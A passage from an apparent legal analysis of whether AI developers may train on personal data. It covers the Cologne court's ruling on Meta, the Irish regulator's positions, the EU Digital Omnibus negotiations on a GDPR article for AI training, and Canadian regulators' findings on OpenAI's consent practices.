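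If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards, but only those that go beyond its existing legal duties count. The board's examples include a pause between collecting the data and training on it, replacing real names with invented ones, and an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The opt-out can count because Article 21 lets a company ask for grounds and refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons, so a company that honours every objection without asking gives people more than the law does.

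The board didn't decide whether any particular company passes the test. It also didn't analyze special category data, beyond restating the main rules.

### Meta's case in Cologne

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three steps to Meta five months later. On 12 May 2025 the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked it to stop Meta from using Facebook and Instagram posts for training from 27 May. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25).

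The association challenged only Meta's use of what adults and institutions had posted publicly. Meta also planned to train on people's interactions with its AI, but the court did not rule on that.

This was an urgent proceeding, so the judges made only a summary review. Meta had to show that it more likely than not needed the data, whereas in a full trial it would have had to convince the judges. The judges also could not refer questions to the CJEU.

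Meta passed the first step easily. It described an assistant that would understand regional customs better, answer questions in chats, and help people plan holidays and draft texts. A commercial interest can be legitimate, and Meta's was not speculative, because training was due to start within days. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office and spoke at the hearing, also accepted that training an AI model can be a legitimate interest.

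The second step was more contentious. The association proposed that Meta use anonymised data or synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, or train only on people's interactions with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify each piece of data.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta persuaded the judges that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. The judges reasoned that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, and that this acceptance would be meaningless if no developer could meet the requirements. They also rejected web scraping as an alternative. Scraping would intrude further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards wouldn't apply, and it would be less suited to teaching a model about regional customs.

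The court was right not to demand a reason for each post. No single birthday message is necessary to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so nobody could pass such a test. But showing that user posts are useful does not show that Meta needs the posts of everyone who hasn't objected. Training only on the posts of people who said yes would be less intrusive. In a later passage on sensitive data, the judges remarked that consent is often hard to obtain with reasonable effort. That is true of strangers in the background of a photograph, but Meta was already writing to its account holders about the training and could have asked them in the same message.

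### Public posts and the objection form

At the third step, Meta's case was much stronger because the posts were public. Anyone could already read them and search engines could find them, so the judges thought training would not usually expose people to new social or professional harm. They considered only the training itself, because people could take separate action over later misuse of the model, such as disinformation.

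The judges also recognised that a model can memorise personal data and repeat it to strangers, that ordinary people can't see how it works, and that data can be removed from it only to a limited extent. To reduce these risks, Meta de-identified the posts before training. heise online's *Cologne ruling* lists the details covered, including full names, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and vehicle registrations. Meta did not conceal faces in photographs. The court accepted that de-identification fell short of anonymisation but had no doubt that it reduced the overall risk.

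Meta also let users keep their posts out of training, either by making them private, which took a single setting on Facebook, or by leaving them public and objecting. The court found the objection form simple to use, the notices understandable and the notice period of about six weeks long enough. The association reported that the form had sometimes failed, but the judges treated these failures as isolated problems.

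The judges conceded that an average user can hardly assess the technical questions behind the decision, but said that anyone still in doubt was free to object. This reasoning assumes that users have read the notice and are deciding what to do. In the survey that noyb commissioned the following month, too late for the court to consider, 27% of users had not heard of Meta's plans at all, so the opt-out did not protect them.

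In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, criticises the ruling and questions the evidence that the form worked. The judgment describes a statement by a Meta product director as an affirmation in lieu of an oath, a formal declaration that is a crime in Germany if knowingly false. Pesch spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, and both said the director's statements were informal. Pesch has no evidence that the statements were false, and acknowledges that Meta gave users more control than its rivals did by announcing its plans and accepting objections.

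### Old posts and other people's photographs

The court was stricter with Meta on reasonable expectations than the result suggests. It held that users could expect training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start. Before then, many people did not know that AI systems needed training on large amounts of data. Meta's terms also restricted scraping, which gave users some reason to think their posts were protected.

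Meta had also submitted press releases from other AI companies to show that scraping data for training was common. The judges replied that an industry's practices, which may themselves be abusive, don't determine what people can legitimately expect. GitHub's reliance on "established industry practices" would presumably fail for the same reason.

Yet Meta could train on the older posts too. Its emails told users that it would use everything they had shared publicly since creating their accounts. A user who joined Facebook in 2008 would have written some sixteen years of posts before she could have expected this. The court allowed it because users could object or make their posts private, and because it considered Meta's interest very important. It cited the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, to become a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI.

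Critics can object that this leaves little of the expectations test. Recital 47 of the GDPR suggests that people's interests could override the company's, particularly where they don't reasonably expect further use of their data. If a notice and an opt-out form can make up for that, a company can collect data for one purpose and train on it years later simply by writing to everyone. Defenders of the ruling can reply that expectations are only one factor, and that the EDPB expressly allows safeguards to tip the balance. That is a fair reading of the EDPB's opinion, but the board never suggests that an opt-out will always be enough, and the argument is weaker for users who didn't see the notice.

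The weight the court gave Meta's interest is also open to question. The judges acknowledged that the AI served mainly commercial purposes, but they also counted the EU's wish for trustworthy AI in Meta's favour. That wish doesn't obviously support using data in ways that people didn't expect.

People who appear in other people's posts have no opt-out. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her brother in hospital on her public Instagram account. Only she can object to its use in training, whether or not he uses Instagram. If his football club posts the photograph, nobody can object, because Meta offers no objection form for institutional accounts. The court acknowledged both gaps but still allowed the training, because it considered the effect on such people fairly minor given Meta's other safeguards. A detail that appears only once in an enormous dataset will probably never appear in the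 model's answers.

| Data | Did the court find that people could expect training? | Could the person stop it? | Result of the balancing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own public posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes | Yes, by objecting or making them private | Meta may train |
| A user's own older public posts | No | Yes, in the same ways | Meta may train |
| Someone's data in another person's public post | No such finding | Only if the account holder acts | Meta may train |
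| Someone's data in an institution's public post | No such finding | Only if the institution makes it private | Meta may train |
| Conversations with Meta's AI | Not considered | Not considered | No ruling |

Pesch argues that the court could not know the risk was low. Researchers have extracted training data from several language models, including personal contact details and nearly word-for-word passages, and models also generate false claims about real people. The court considered memorisation, but by Pesch's account it never mentioned in its judgment that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that others can build into many products. A model used only to transcribe voice messages would have far fewer opportunities to reveal its training data.

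Pesch also accepts that research is at an early stage and that most results don't carry over from one model to another. So the evidence doesn't show that the judges were wrong about the hospital photograph. Pesch and the judges disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. Pesch thinks no court should allow the training until companies have studied the risks, which they could lawfully do by training models for research alone. The Cologne judges asked only whether Meta's safeguards would probably work.

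The opt-out was the main justification for training on old posts, but it can't justify training on data about people who can't use it. For them, the ruling rests almost entirely on the judgement that the harm is small.

### What the EU Court said about Meta's advertising

Critics of training without consent often cite the CJEU's 2023 judgment in the case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21). The case arose from personalised advertising, but the court also considered "product improvement" as a reason for using the data. As the EDPB notes in its opinion, the court didn't rule this out as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact on users and the fact that they had no reason to expect it.

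Like Meta's personalised advertising, AI training happens on a huge scale, and companies commonly describe it as a way to improve their products. The counterargument is that the advertising case was about profiles of individuals. Meta used what it knew about a person to decide what to show her, whereas a language model learns general patterns and its developer usually has no interest in her. Largely for this reason, the Cologne court did not apply the 2023 judgment when it considered sensitive data, finding that training was not sufficiently comparable to personalised advertising.

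This difference makes training less intrusive in one respect, but the Cologne judges also held that training a stand-alone AI model goes far beyond the product improvement that users might expect. The Hamburg commissioner drew the same distinction at the hearing. Judged by what users expect, Meta's training is harder to defend than product improvement, a justification the CJEU had already doubted.

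### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. The Cologne court was certain that Meta's dataset would contain such data. It also quoted the CJEU's holding in C-252/21 that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition.

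One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The judges applied it to users who write about themselves in public posts, since they must know that anyone can read those posts. It can't apply to the photograph of the brother in hospital, because only he could give up that protection.

For people like him, the judges held that the prohibition takes effect only once they ask Meta to remove their data from the post or the training set. The judges relied on a 2019 CJEU judgment that search engines have to check links to sensitive information only after the person concerned complains. They argued that a literal reading of the prohibition would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU. They also reasoned that lawmakers knew how developers train models and wanted Europe to lead, so they would surely have created an exception if they had thought one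 was needed.

This is the least convincing part of the ruling. The CJEU had already held that the prohibition applies whether or not a company is looking for sensitive information, as the Cologne judges acknowledged. Unlike a search engine, which points to pages that other people have published, Meta chooses what goes into its training set. The brother would also have to ask for the removal of a photograph that he may not know exists. Lawmakers' silence is ambiguous, because they may have meant to leave the prohibition in place. The EDPB's opinion quotes a 2024 report by its ChatGPT task force, under which the use of special category data is lawful only if one of the listed exceptions also applies.

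The practical worry is still serious. Almost any large collection of web text contains information about someone's health or religion, so a literal reading of the law would threaten far more than Meta's plans. That may be a better reason to change the law than to read an exception into it, and the European Commission has since proposed a change.

The judges were unsure and said they would consider referring the question to the CJEU in a full trial. Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer who welcomed the decision, told heise online that parts of the reasoning were quite surprising and that it remained to be seen whether the CJEU would support them. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

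### Combining Facebook and Instagram

The association also argued that Meta needed users' consent under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits the power of the largest platforms. The DMA forbids these platforms to combine personal data from different core services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set.

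The court held that this wasn't "combining" in the legal sense. It read the rule as covering links between one person's data across services, for example to build a profile of her, whereas Meta would only be putting partly de-identified fragments into one unstructured collection. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that the law aims to stop large platforms from exploiting the advantages of pooled data, which supports the association's reading.

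The two people Pesch interviewed said that the judges had taken the opposite view at the hearing, calling the plan a clear violation and suggesting that Meta wait two or three months or start with one platform. Meta refused, and the next day the court ruled in its favour. Judges can change their minds, and one of the two witnesses was on the losing side. But the official minutes of the six-hour hearing run to three pages and don't record the discussion, so outsiders can't check what was said.

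Meta had relied on a European Commission decision that was still confidential, and gave the court an excerpt of less than two pages. The Commission published the whole decision in June 2025. It concerns Meta's advertising, and Pesch finds nothing in it that settles whether the rule covers AI training.

### How far the German rulings reach

The Cologne ruling is final, according to the German law firm Loschelder (2025), but it decided only whether to grant an urgent order against Meta. A court hearing the main case could require fuller evidence, refer questions to the CJEU and reach a different result. No court seems to have ruled in a main case since.

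Companies can still draw some encouragement from the decision. The law firm Freshfields (2025) describes the court's dismissal of the application as convincing, but Taylor Wessing warns that it gives no "free pass", because each company has to show its own interest, need for the data and safeguards. A company that trained on private messages, or offered no opt-out, could not rely on much of the court's reasoning.

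In a second German case, the Dutch foundation SOMI asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025 to stop Meta's training, which had already begun. On 12 August the court dismissed the application as inadmissible, holding that the matter wasn't urgent because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. Pesch objects that planned training and training already under way are different matters, and that Meta's descriptions of its plans kept changing. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, so its decision isn't a second endorsement of Meta's position.

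The Hamburg commissioner's position shifted several times. In July 2024 the office argued in a paper that large language models don't contain personal data. By the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch's sources, the commissioner had abandoned that view and expressed serious concerns about Meta's training. The judgment describes a milder position, in which the commissioner agreed that Meta had a legitimate interest and, in principle, needed the data, but had doubts about details such as number plates and credit card numbers. The commissioner also thought users could expect training only from 27 May 2025, almost a year later than the date the court chose.

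The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner had meanwhile begun separate urgent proceedings. A second article by Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the commissioner meant to ban Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months. After the court ruled, the commissioner dropped the plan in favour of a consistent European position. On the day training began, the commissioner told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that they could object at any time.

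### Where the Irish regulator drew the line

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has probably influenced these companies more than the German courts have. In March 2024, Meta told the regulator that it planned to train on public posts. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes made before Meta went ahead, including a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps, longer notice, de-identification, and filters on the model's output. The regulator also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures were working.

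The regulator issued the statement on the eve of the Cologne hearing. It had chosen not to prohibit the training and said it would keep watching, but it gave no formal approval. Pesch complains that the judges gave too much weight to a one-page document with no legal reasoning. That criticism is fair, but the regulator had obtained real improvements, which no German court had done.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission took a much clearer position, calling training on data that AI agents take from private messages a serious intrusion and "not compliant with the GDPR". These agents can connect to a user's email or messaging accounts and act for her. The regulator had been dealing with several companies over such agents in the preceding weeks. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that several of those companies had originally planned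 to train on this data but have now promised not to.

Part of its reasoning concerns the people a user corresponds with. If a man connects an agent to his email, a friend who writes to him about her divorce probably doesn't know that the agent exists. She is in much the same position as the brother in the hospital photograph, except that her words were never public. The Cologne court's argument that training does such people hardly any harm depends mostly on the material being public, so little of it applies to her.

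The regulator's stance may also affect an exception in Meta's rules. Pesch reports that in September 2025 Meta promised, in its information on objections, not to train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat chose to share them with its AI. One participant could therefore expose everyone else's messages to training.

### Conversations with a chatbot

None of these decisions settles whether a company can rely on legitimate interest to train on people's conversations with a chatbot. The Cologne court considered only public posts. The Irish regulator gives email and direct messages as examples of private communications. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which suggests that it doesn't regard all default-on training as unlawful.

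Google relies on legitimate interest to train on what people type into Gemini, such as a woman's question about whether she can drink wine while taking an antidepressant. Some of the reasoning in the Cologne ruling on Meta would help Google. The woman gave her words directly to the AI, and Taylor Wessing reads the ruling as suggesting that a company may need to explain less when training improves the product people are already using. The consumer association itself proposed training on interactions with Meta's AI as a less intrusive alternative to training on public posts.

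But Google couldn't argue that her question was already public, or use the exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public, because she told only a chatbot about her medication. It would need another exception, such as her explicit consent, or have to persuade a court that the prohibition doesn't apply until she asks Google to remove the chat. The Cologne judges adopted that theory for data in public posts, and even then they thought the CJEU might have to decide. The Irish regulator now insists that companies may train on special category data only in full compliance with the GDPR, and it has obtained commitments from several not to use such data at all.

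## The EU proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The GDPR doesn't mention AI training, so the Cologne judges had to work out an exception for sensitive data themselves. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed adding rules on AI training to the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which Taylor Wessing (2025) divides into quick fixes to the AI Act and more complex changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other data laws. The Commission promoted the package as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The AI Act changes have been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

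### What the Commission proposed

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would let a company rely on legitimate interest when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system. SealMetrics' *AI Act Amendments in the Digital Omnibus* reproduces the wording, which keeps the balancing test. A company could not use the data if the person's interests outweighed its own, particularly if the person was a child. It would still need consent wherever another law expressly requires it.

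The law firm Osborne Clarke lists the article's safeguards. A company would have to limit the personal data it selected and trained on, stop the finished model from disclosing data it had retained, tell people more about the training, and give them an unconditional right to object. That right would have been a gain for users over Article 21, and would have ruled out objection forms like Meta's in 2024, which required an explanation.

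Recital 31 would have guided the balancing. The factors it lists are whether the company's interest benefits the person and society, for example by removing bias from a model, and what people can reasonably expect given their relationship with the company.

A separate exception covered special category data. Companies would have to try to keep such data out of their training sets and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep it out of the model's answers.

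### How the Council changed its mind

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has to agree on the law with the European Parliament. Several governments disliked the AI article, Article 88c, at first. In March 2026 comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that the GDPR is meant to be technologically neutral, applying the same rules whatever tools a company uses. Article 88c would cover a company that studied its users' messages with AI but not one that used ordinary statistics.

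By April the Council seemed to have dropped the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April explicitly rejected it. Reports on the next draft, dated 21 May, differed. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported new language allowing AI developers to rely on legitimate interest, whereas Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the AI provision had been deleted. They can both be right, because much of what remained of the Commission's reforms had moved into recitals, which don't bind courts as articles do.

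Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and put the article back, now numbered 88bis. Under the Irish draft of 3 September, processing in the context of AI "may be carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller" (quoted in Dunkel, *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*, 2026). noyb published the leaked draft on 21 September. Two days later ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, protested in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that Ireland had removed the Commission's protection for children and its safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and objection. ETUCE acknowledged that the general balancing test, which gives children's interests particular weight, still applied.

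Ireland is also the EU base of most of the large American AI companies. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reported doubts about whether Ireland could be an honest broker, and described a reception Google hosted in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had nevertheless adopted its position on 21 October.

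### The three texts compared

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the closest account of the approved article. It reports that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under the existing Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test remains. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis and that people have a right to object.

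| | Commission, November 2025 | Irish draft, September 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the article allows | Relying on legitimate interest where AI needs the data | Processing for "a legitimate interest" in the context of AI | Relying on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) |
| Balancing test | Repeated in the article | Left to Article 6(1)(f) | Applies through Article 6(1)(f) |
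| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary Article 21 right | Ordinary Article 21 right, restated |
| Other safeguards | Data minimisation, transparency, protection against disclosure | Specific safeguards removed | A general duty to take protective measures |
| Special category data | Exception for data left over despite efforts to exclude it | Probably a narrow exception, as in the Council's May and October texts | Exception for incidental, leftover data only |

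The Council's version drops the word "unconditional", which was in the first text, and for most users this is the biggest loss. A company could again ask people to explain why they object, but that would be risky because an easy opt-out was one of Meta's better arguments in Cologne.

The Council's text allows special category data in a training set only if it ends up there incidentally. Companies must delete it when they find it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. For the brother photographed in hospital, this is a little stricter than the Cologne ruling, because Meta would have to act when it found the photograph, even if he had not complained.

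A question to Gemini about wine and antidepressants is harder to classify. Google knows that people ask chatbots about their health and chooses to train on chats, even though it isn't looking for medical information. Agence Europe reported that the exception in the May draft would not cover data collected through prompts, meaning what people type into an AI system. Cornelißen mentions no such limit in the October text. If negotiators dropped it, companies that train on conversations gained more from the last five months of bargaining than companies that train on public posts.

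The Council also added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. Such data would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people in it. If a chatbot company sold coded conversations to a developer that couldn't identify the writers, the seller would still need a legal basis for the sale. But the GDPR wouldn't cover what the buyer did with the conversations, and the writers would have no right under it to object to the buyer's training. Since chats can identify people even without names, a lot would depend on how strictly regulators judge whether a buyer can identify the writers.

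### Legal certainty and European models

Supporters of the article argue that doubt about the law has held back European developers. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the Commission's version, lists the article as one of the package's three gains because it removes "significant legal uncertainty" and confirms that large-scale training doesn't always need consent. CERRE also points to uses where people and developers want the same thing, such as reducing bias or building models that handle more of Europe's languages.

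This argument is reasonable, and it is strongest for small companies. Meta could afford to defend its AI training in court in Cologne and negotiate with the Irish regulator for a year. A start-up probably can't, and may avoid personal data altogether rather than guess how a court would weigh its interests.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus*. They saw no need for a specific provision on AI, because the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI in its 2024 opinion. The EDPB's summary of the joint opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, lists the provision among changes that need fine-tuning. The authorities objected more strongly to the Commission's plans to redefine personal data, which the Council has since largely abandoned. According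 to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they welcomed the exception for special category data, subject to conditions.

An EDPB opinion is weaker than legislation because a court can disagree with it, so an article would add some certainty. But it would settle only whether a company may ever rely on legitimate interest for AI training. Companies mostly worry about whether they would pass the legitimate interest test, and the article leaves that to regulators and courts to decide case by case. According to Beck's *Digital Omnibus*, a paper by two German lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, similarly concludes that the Commission's version essentially confirms what already applies and doesn't solve companies' main problems. The exception for special category data would probably give developers more certainty than the AI article, because the existing law on that point is much worse for them.

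Some of the people who would have to apply the new rules also oppose them. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small, and banks and insurers aren't the developers the proposed GDPR article is meant to help.

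### Would AI companies' interests usually prevail?

Two days after the Council's decision, noyb's *AI* (2026) called the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb claims that any use of personal data in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, and that companies' profits would usually override people's right to data protection. It adds that the only safeguards the Council names, Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, would apply anyway.

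The claim about automatic lawfulness goes further than the wording. A company relying on Article 6(1)(f) through the new article would still have to meet that provision's conditions, so it must need the data and pass the balancing test. Governments could have made all AI training lawful by adding it to the list of legal grounds in Article 6, but they didn't. The Irish draft was easier to read noyb's way, at least in the words Dunkel quotes, which mention a legitimate interest without any conditions.

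noyb is mostly right about the safeguards. Article 24 already requires every controller to take suitable measures, and Article 21 already covers any use based on legitimate interest. Cornelißen reports that the Council would apply the right to object to AI whatever the legal basis, which would be a small addition, for instance where a company relies on its contract with the user. It would add nothing for the training that Google, Meta and GitHub do on the basis of legitimate interest.

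The prediction that companies would usually win is more plausible than the claim about automatic lawfulness. Judges tend to assume that lawmakers add an article for a reason. If Article 88bis changes neither the conditions nor the safeguards, a court looking for its purpose may decide that lawmakers wanted AI development to be given more weight when balancing interests. ETUCE fears such a "legislative presumption". The Cologne court already counted the EU's ambitions for AI in Meta's favour based on a general aim in the AI Act, and a dedicated article in the GDPR would be much stronger support. A company could also point out that the Council removed an unconditional right to object from the text.

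A court could go only so far, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and the CJEU would have to interpret the new article consistently with it. In 2023 the CJEU doubted that product improvement could justify Meta's use of data on a huge scale. So noyb misreads the text but could turn out to be partly right about its effects, especially in close cases. Negotiators could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence stating that the article doesn't change the weight of either side's interests.

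noyb also argues that the change would mainly help American companies, because few European firms hold comparable amounts of data. For user data this is hard to dispute. A European start-up may gain legal certainty, but it doesn't have two decades of Facebook posts to train on.

Its account of the politics is less reliable. noyb writes that the Council acted with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against the position, together with Austria and Estonia. According to Rudl and Cornelißen, Germany's objections were about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote doesn't show that Germany opposed the AI article.

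### Where the negotiations stand

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The Council has a negotiating position, and Rudl expects the Parliament to have one in February 2027. Negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission will then try to agree on a common text, and any line of the Council's version could change.

The Parliament's position is hard to predict. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and they have different priorities. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in early October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart. The campaign group Liberties had earlier described the Council as the defender of the GDPR's core protections and the Parliament as more likely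 to cut them. The Council has since moved much closer to the Commission's position on AI, so people who want an unconditional right to object may now have to rely on the Parliament.

### What the change would do to consent

If the article becomes law, AI companies in Europe will have even less reason to argue that silence is consent, because they could cite a provision that lets them train without consent if they pass the balancing test. But the article doesn't change what counts as consent. Someone who leaves Keep Activity on would be agreeing to no more than they do today, even if Google's right to train on their chats were clearer.

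Governments often allow the use of people's data without asking each person, as they do for a census, and a law can be a good justification for that. But a company relying on such a law shouldn't tell its users that they chose to take part.

The result would resemble EU copyright law, but with a weaker right to refuse. A photographer can reserve her rights without giving a reason, but under the Council's text, someone who appears in her photograph might have to give a reason for refusing.

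## Consent and training outside the European Union

In Europe, a company that lacks consent can often rely on legitimate interest. Canada's federal privacy law has no general equivalent, so OpenAI had to argue there that the people whose data trained ChatGPT had consented to that use. But Canadian law recognises implied consent, which a person can give without ticking a box or saying anything. Canada is therefore a better test than the EU of whether leaving a default unchanged can ever count as consent.

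Indian law also starts from consent but leaves less room for implied consent. Brazil follows the European model fairly closely, while the United States relies mostly on contracts and consumer protection law.

### Canada's findings on OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated OpenAI and published their findings on 6 May 2026. The full report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. OpenAI has since retired both.

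Under Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, a company needs consent unless a listed exception applies. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or if the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm. Otherwise, implied consent can be enough. OpenAI claimed implied consent for both web data and users' chats, and the regulators considered the two separately.

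More than 99% of OpenAI's pretraining data came from public websites, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI argued that it could not notify everyone mentioned on those sites, that it had published its practices, and that people who post on the open web expect others to collect what they post, as search engines do.

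The three regulators disagreed. They reasoned that because OpenAI had not excluded social media or sites aimed at children, the data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children. Much of the data was also years old, and in their view nobody could have expected it to be used to train a kind of product that the public had barely heard of. OpenAI also could not assume that the people described in the data had posted it themselves.

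OpenAI also thought an opt-out was the right form of consent for web data. The regulators replied that most people had no reason to look for one. They cited a 2004 Federal Court of Appeal decision for the principle that people who don't know about an opt-out may not have validly consented. That principle is close to Simmons's view that silence is consent only if the person knows that the situation calls for an answer.

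OpenAI had a better case for training on chats. Users typed them into ChatGPT themselves, and people who opened an account saw a notice that "Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models" and had to click a button to continue. The regulators accepted that training on chats served an appropriate purpose and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. In Europe, a finding like that would strongly support a claim of legitimate interest, but in Canada OpenAI still needed consent.

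The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on chats. OpenAI had separated chats from accounts and filtered out some identifiers, but the filter left in opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health or sexuality. Many early users also didn't understand what training involved, including that human reviewers might read their chats, and a one-time notice was not enough to inform them. People who used ChatGPT without an account, which became possible in April 2024, saw the notice only after sending a message and receiving a reply.

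### A "negligible" number of opt-outs

The investigation also produced rare evidence of how many people opt out. OpenAI told the regulators that by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, only a "negligible" number of Canadian users had opted out of training, though the report gives no figure.

The regulators didn't accept that the other users were content, because people who didn't expect the training were unlikely to look for a way to refuse it. Until April 2024, users who turned off training in their account settings also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a deceptive design because OpenAI had no need to tie the two together. Users who knew about a separate opt-out form could submit it instead and keep their history.

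The regulators' third explanation is weaker. For a time, people who used ChatGPT without an account in a phone's web browser had no opt-out in their settings, which OpenAI fixed only in November 2025. This was a failing, but it can't explain a figure from October 2023, when ChatGPT still required an account.

The other two explanations are enough to make the figure poor evidence of agreement. A more recent figure would be useful, since OpenAI has now separated training from chat history. If the opt-out rate rose sharply after April 2024, many earlier users were probably putting up with training to keep their chats. If it barely moved, ignorance or indifference would be a better explanation.

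### Why the Canadian regulators reached different conclusions

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law, but they disagreed about whether it had since put things right.

The federal commissioner now accepts that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for both web data and chats, partly because a new tool masks identifying details before training. OpenAI tested the tool on a public benchmark after some additional training on examples from that benchmark. It caught 98–99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. The commissioner also reasons that generative AI has become so common that people are more likely to expect companies to train on public posts and chats.

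The argument about masking is reasonable, although the commissioner relied on OpenAI's account of how well it works. The argument about expectations is more troubling. OpenAI trained on people's data without valid consent, its product became popular, and the commissioner then used that popularity to help establish consent. The commissioner infers awareness from widespread use, but many of Kwesi and colleagues' participants used chatbots regularly without considering that the company might train on their words. The Cologne court was more careful when it refused to let industry practice determine what Meta's users could expect.

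British Columbia and Alberta have more detailed statutes, which left their regulators less freedom. Scassa points out in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that neither law contains the term "implied consent". British Columbia's law instead recognises "implicit consent" in defined situations. One is when a person voluntarily provides information for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable person. Another is when a company gives a person understandable notice and reasonable time to decline, she doesn't decline, and the use is reasonable given the information's sensitivity. Alberta's law has similar rules.

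Of these laws, the rule on notices comes closest to Simmons's boardroom example, because it treats silence as consent only after a clear question and a fair chance to answer. OpenAI's web scraping can't satisfy this rule, because OpenAI sent no notice to the people whose posts it collected. The privacy commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data under their laws, no matter how good its filters are.

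Chats are different because a chatbot company can send its users a notice with a deadline for opting out. The two provincial regulators made no finding on whether OpenAI's newer safeguards are enough for chats. A well-designed opt-out might in principle be valid consent in British Columbia, but the company would still have to show that it was reasonable to use information as sensitive as a question about antidepressants.

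Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, decided that people who saw OpenAI's notice when they opened an account or the app had been properly informed and had validly consented to training. It had first thought that OpenAI's notice was inadequate, but it had not yet learned of this other one. It decided that the same was not true of people who used the website without an account, because they got the notice too late.

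But Quebec also regulates the default. Since September 2023, section 9.1 of its private-sector privacy law has required any technological service with privacy settings to start at the highest level of confidentiality, without the user having to do anything. ChatGPT had training on by default, so OpenAI broke the law even though it had obtained valid consent from its account holders.

OpenAI argued that section 9.1 covers only settings that control who else can see a person's information, not how a company uses it internally. It also argued that users had taken a positive step by clicking "continue" and accepting the terms. The regulator rejected the first argument because lawmakers had described privacy settings as "primarily" about sharing data, which implies that they can cover other uses, and because a model may in any case reveal training data to other users. It rejected the second because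 section 9.1 was meant to let people choose the setting, and clicking "continue" only let them choose whether to use ChatGPT.

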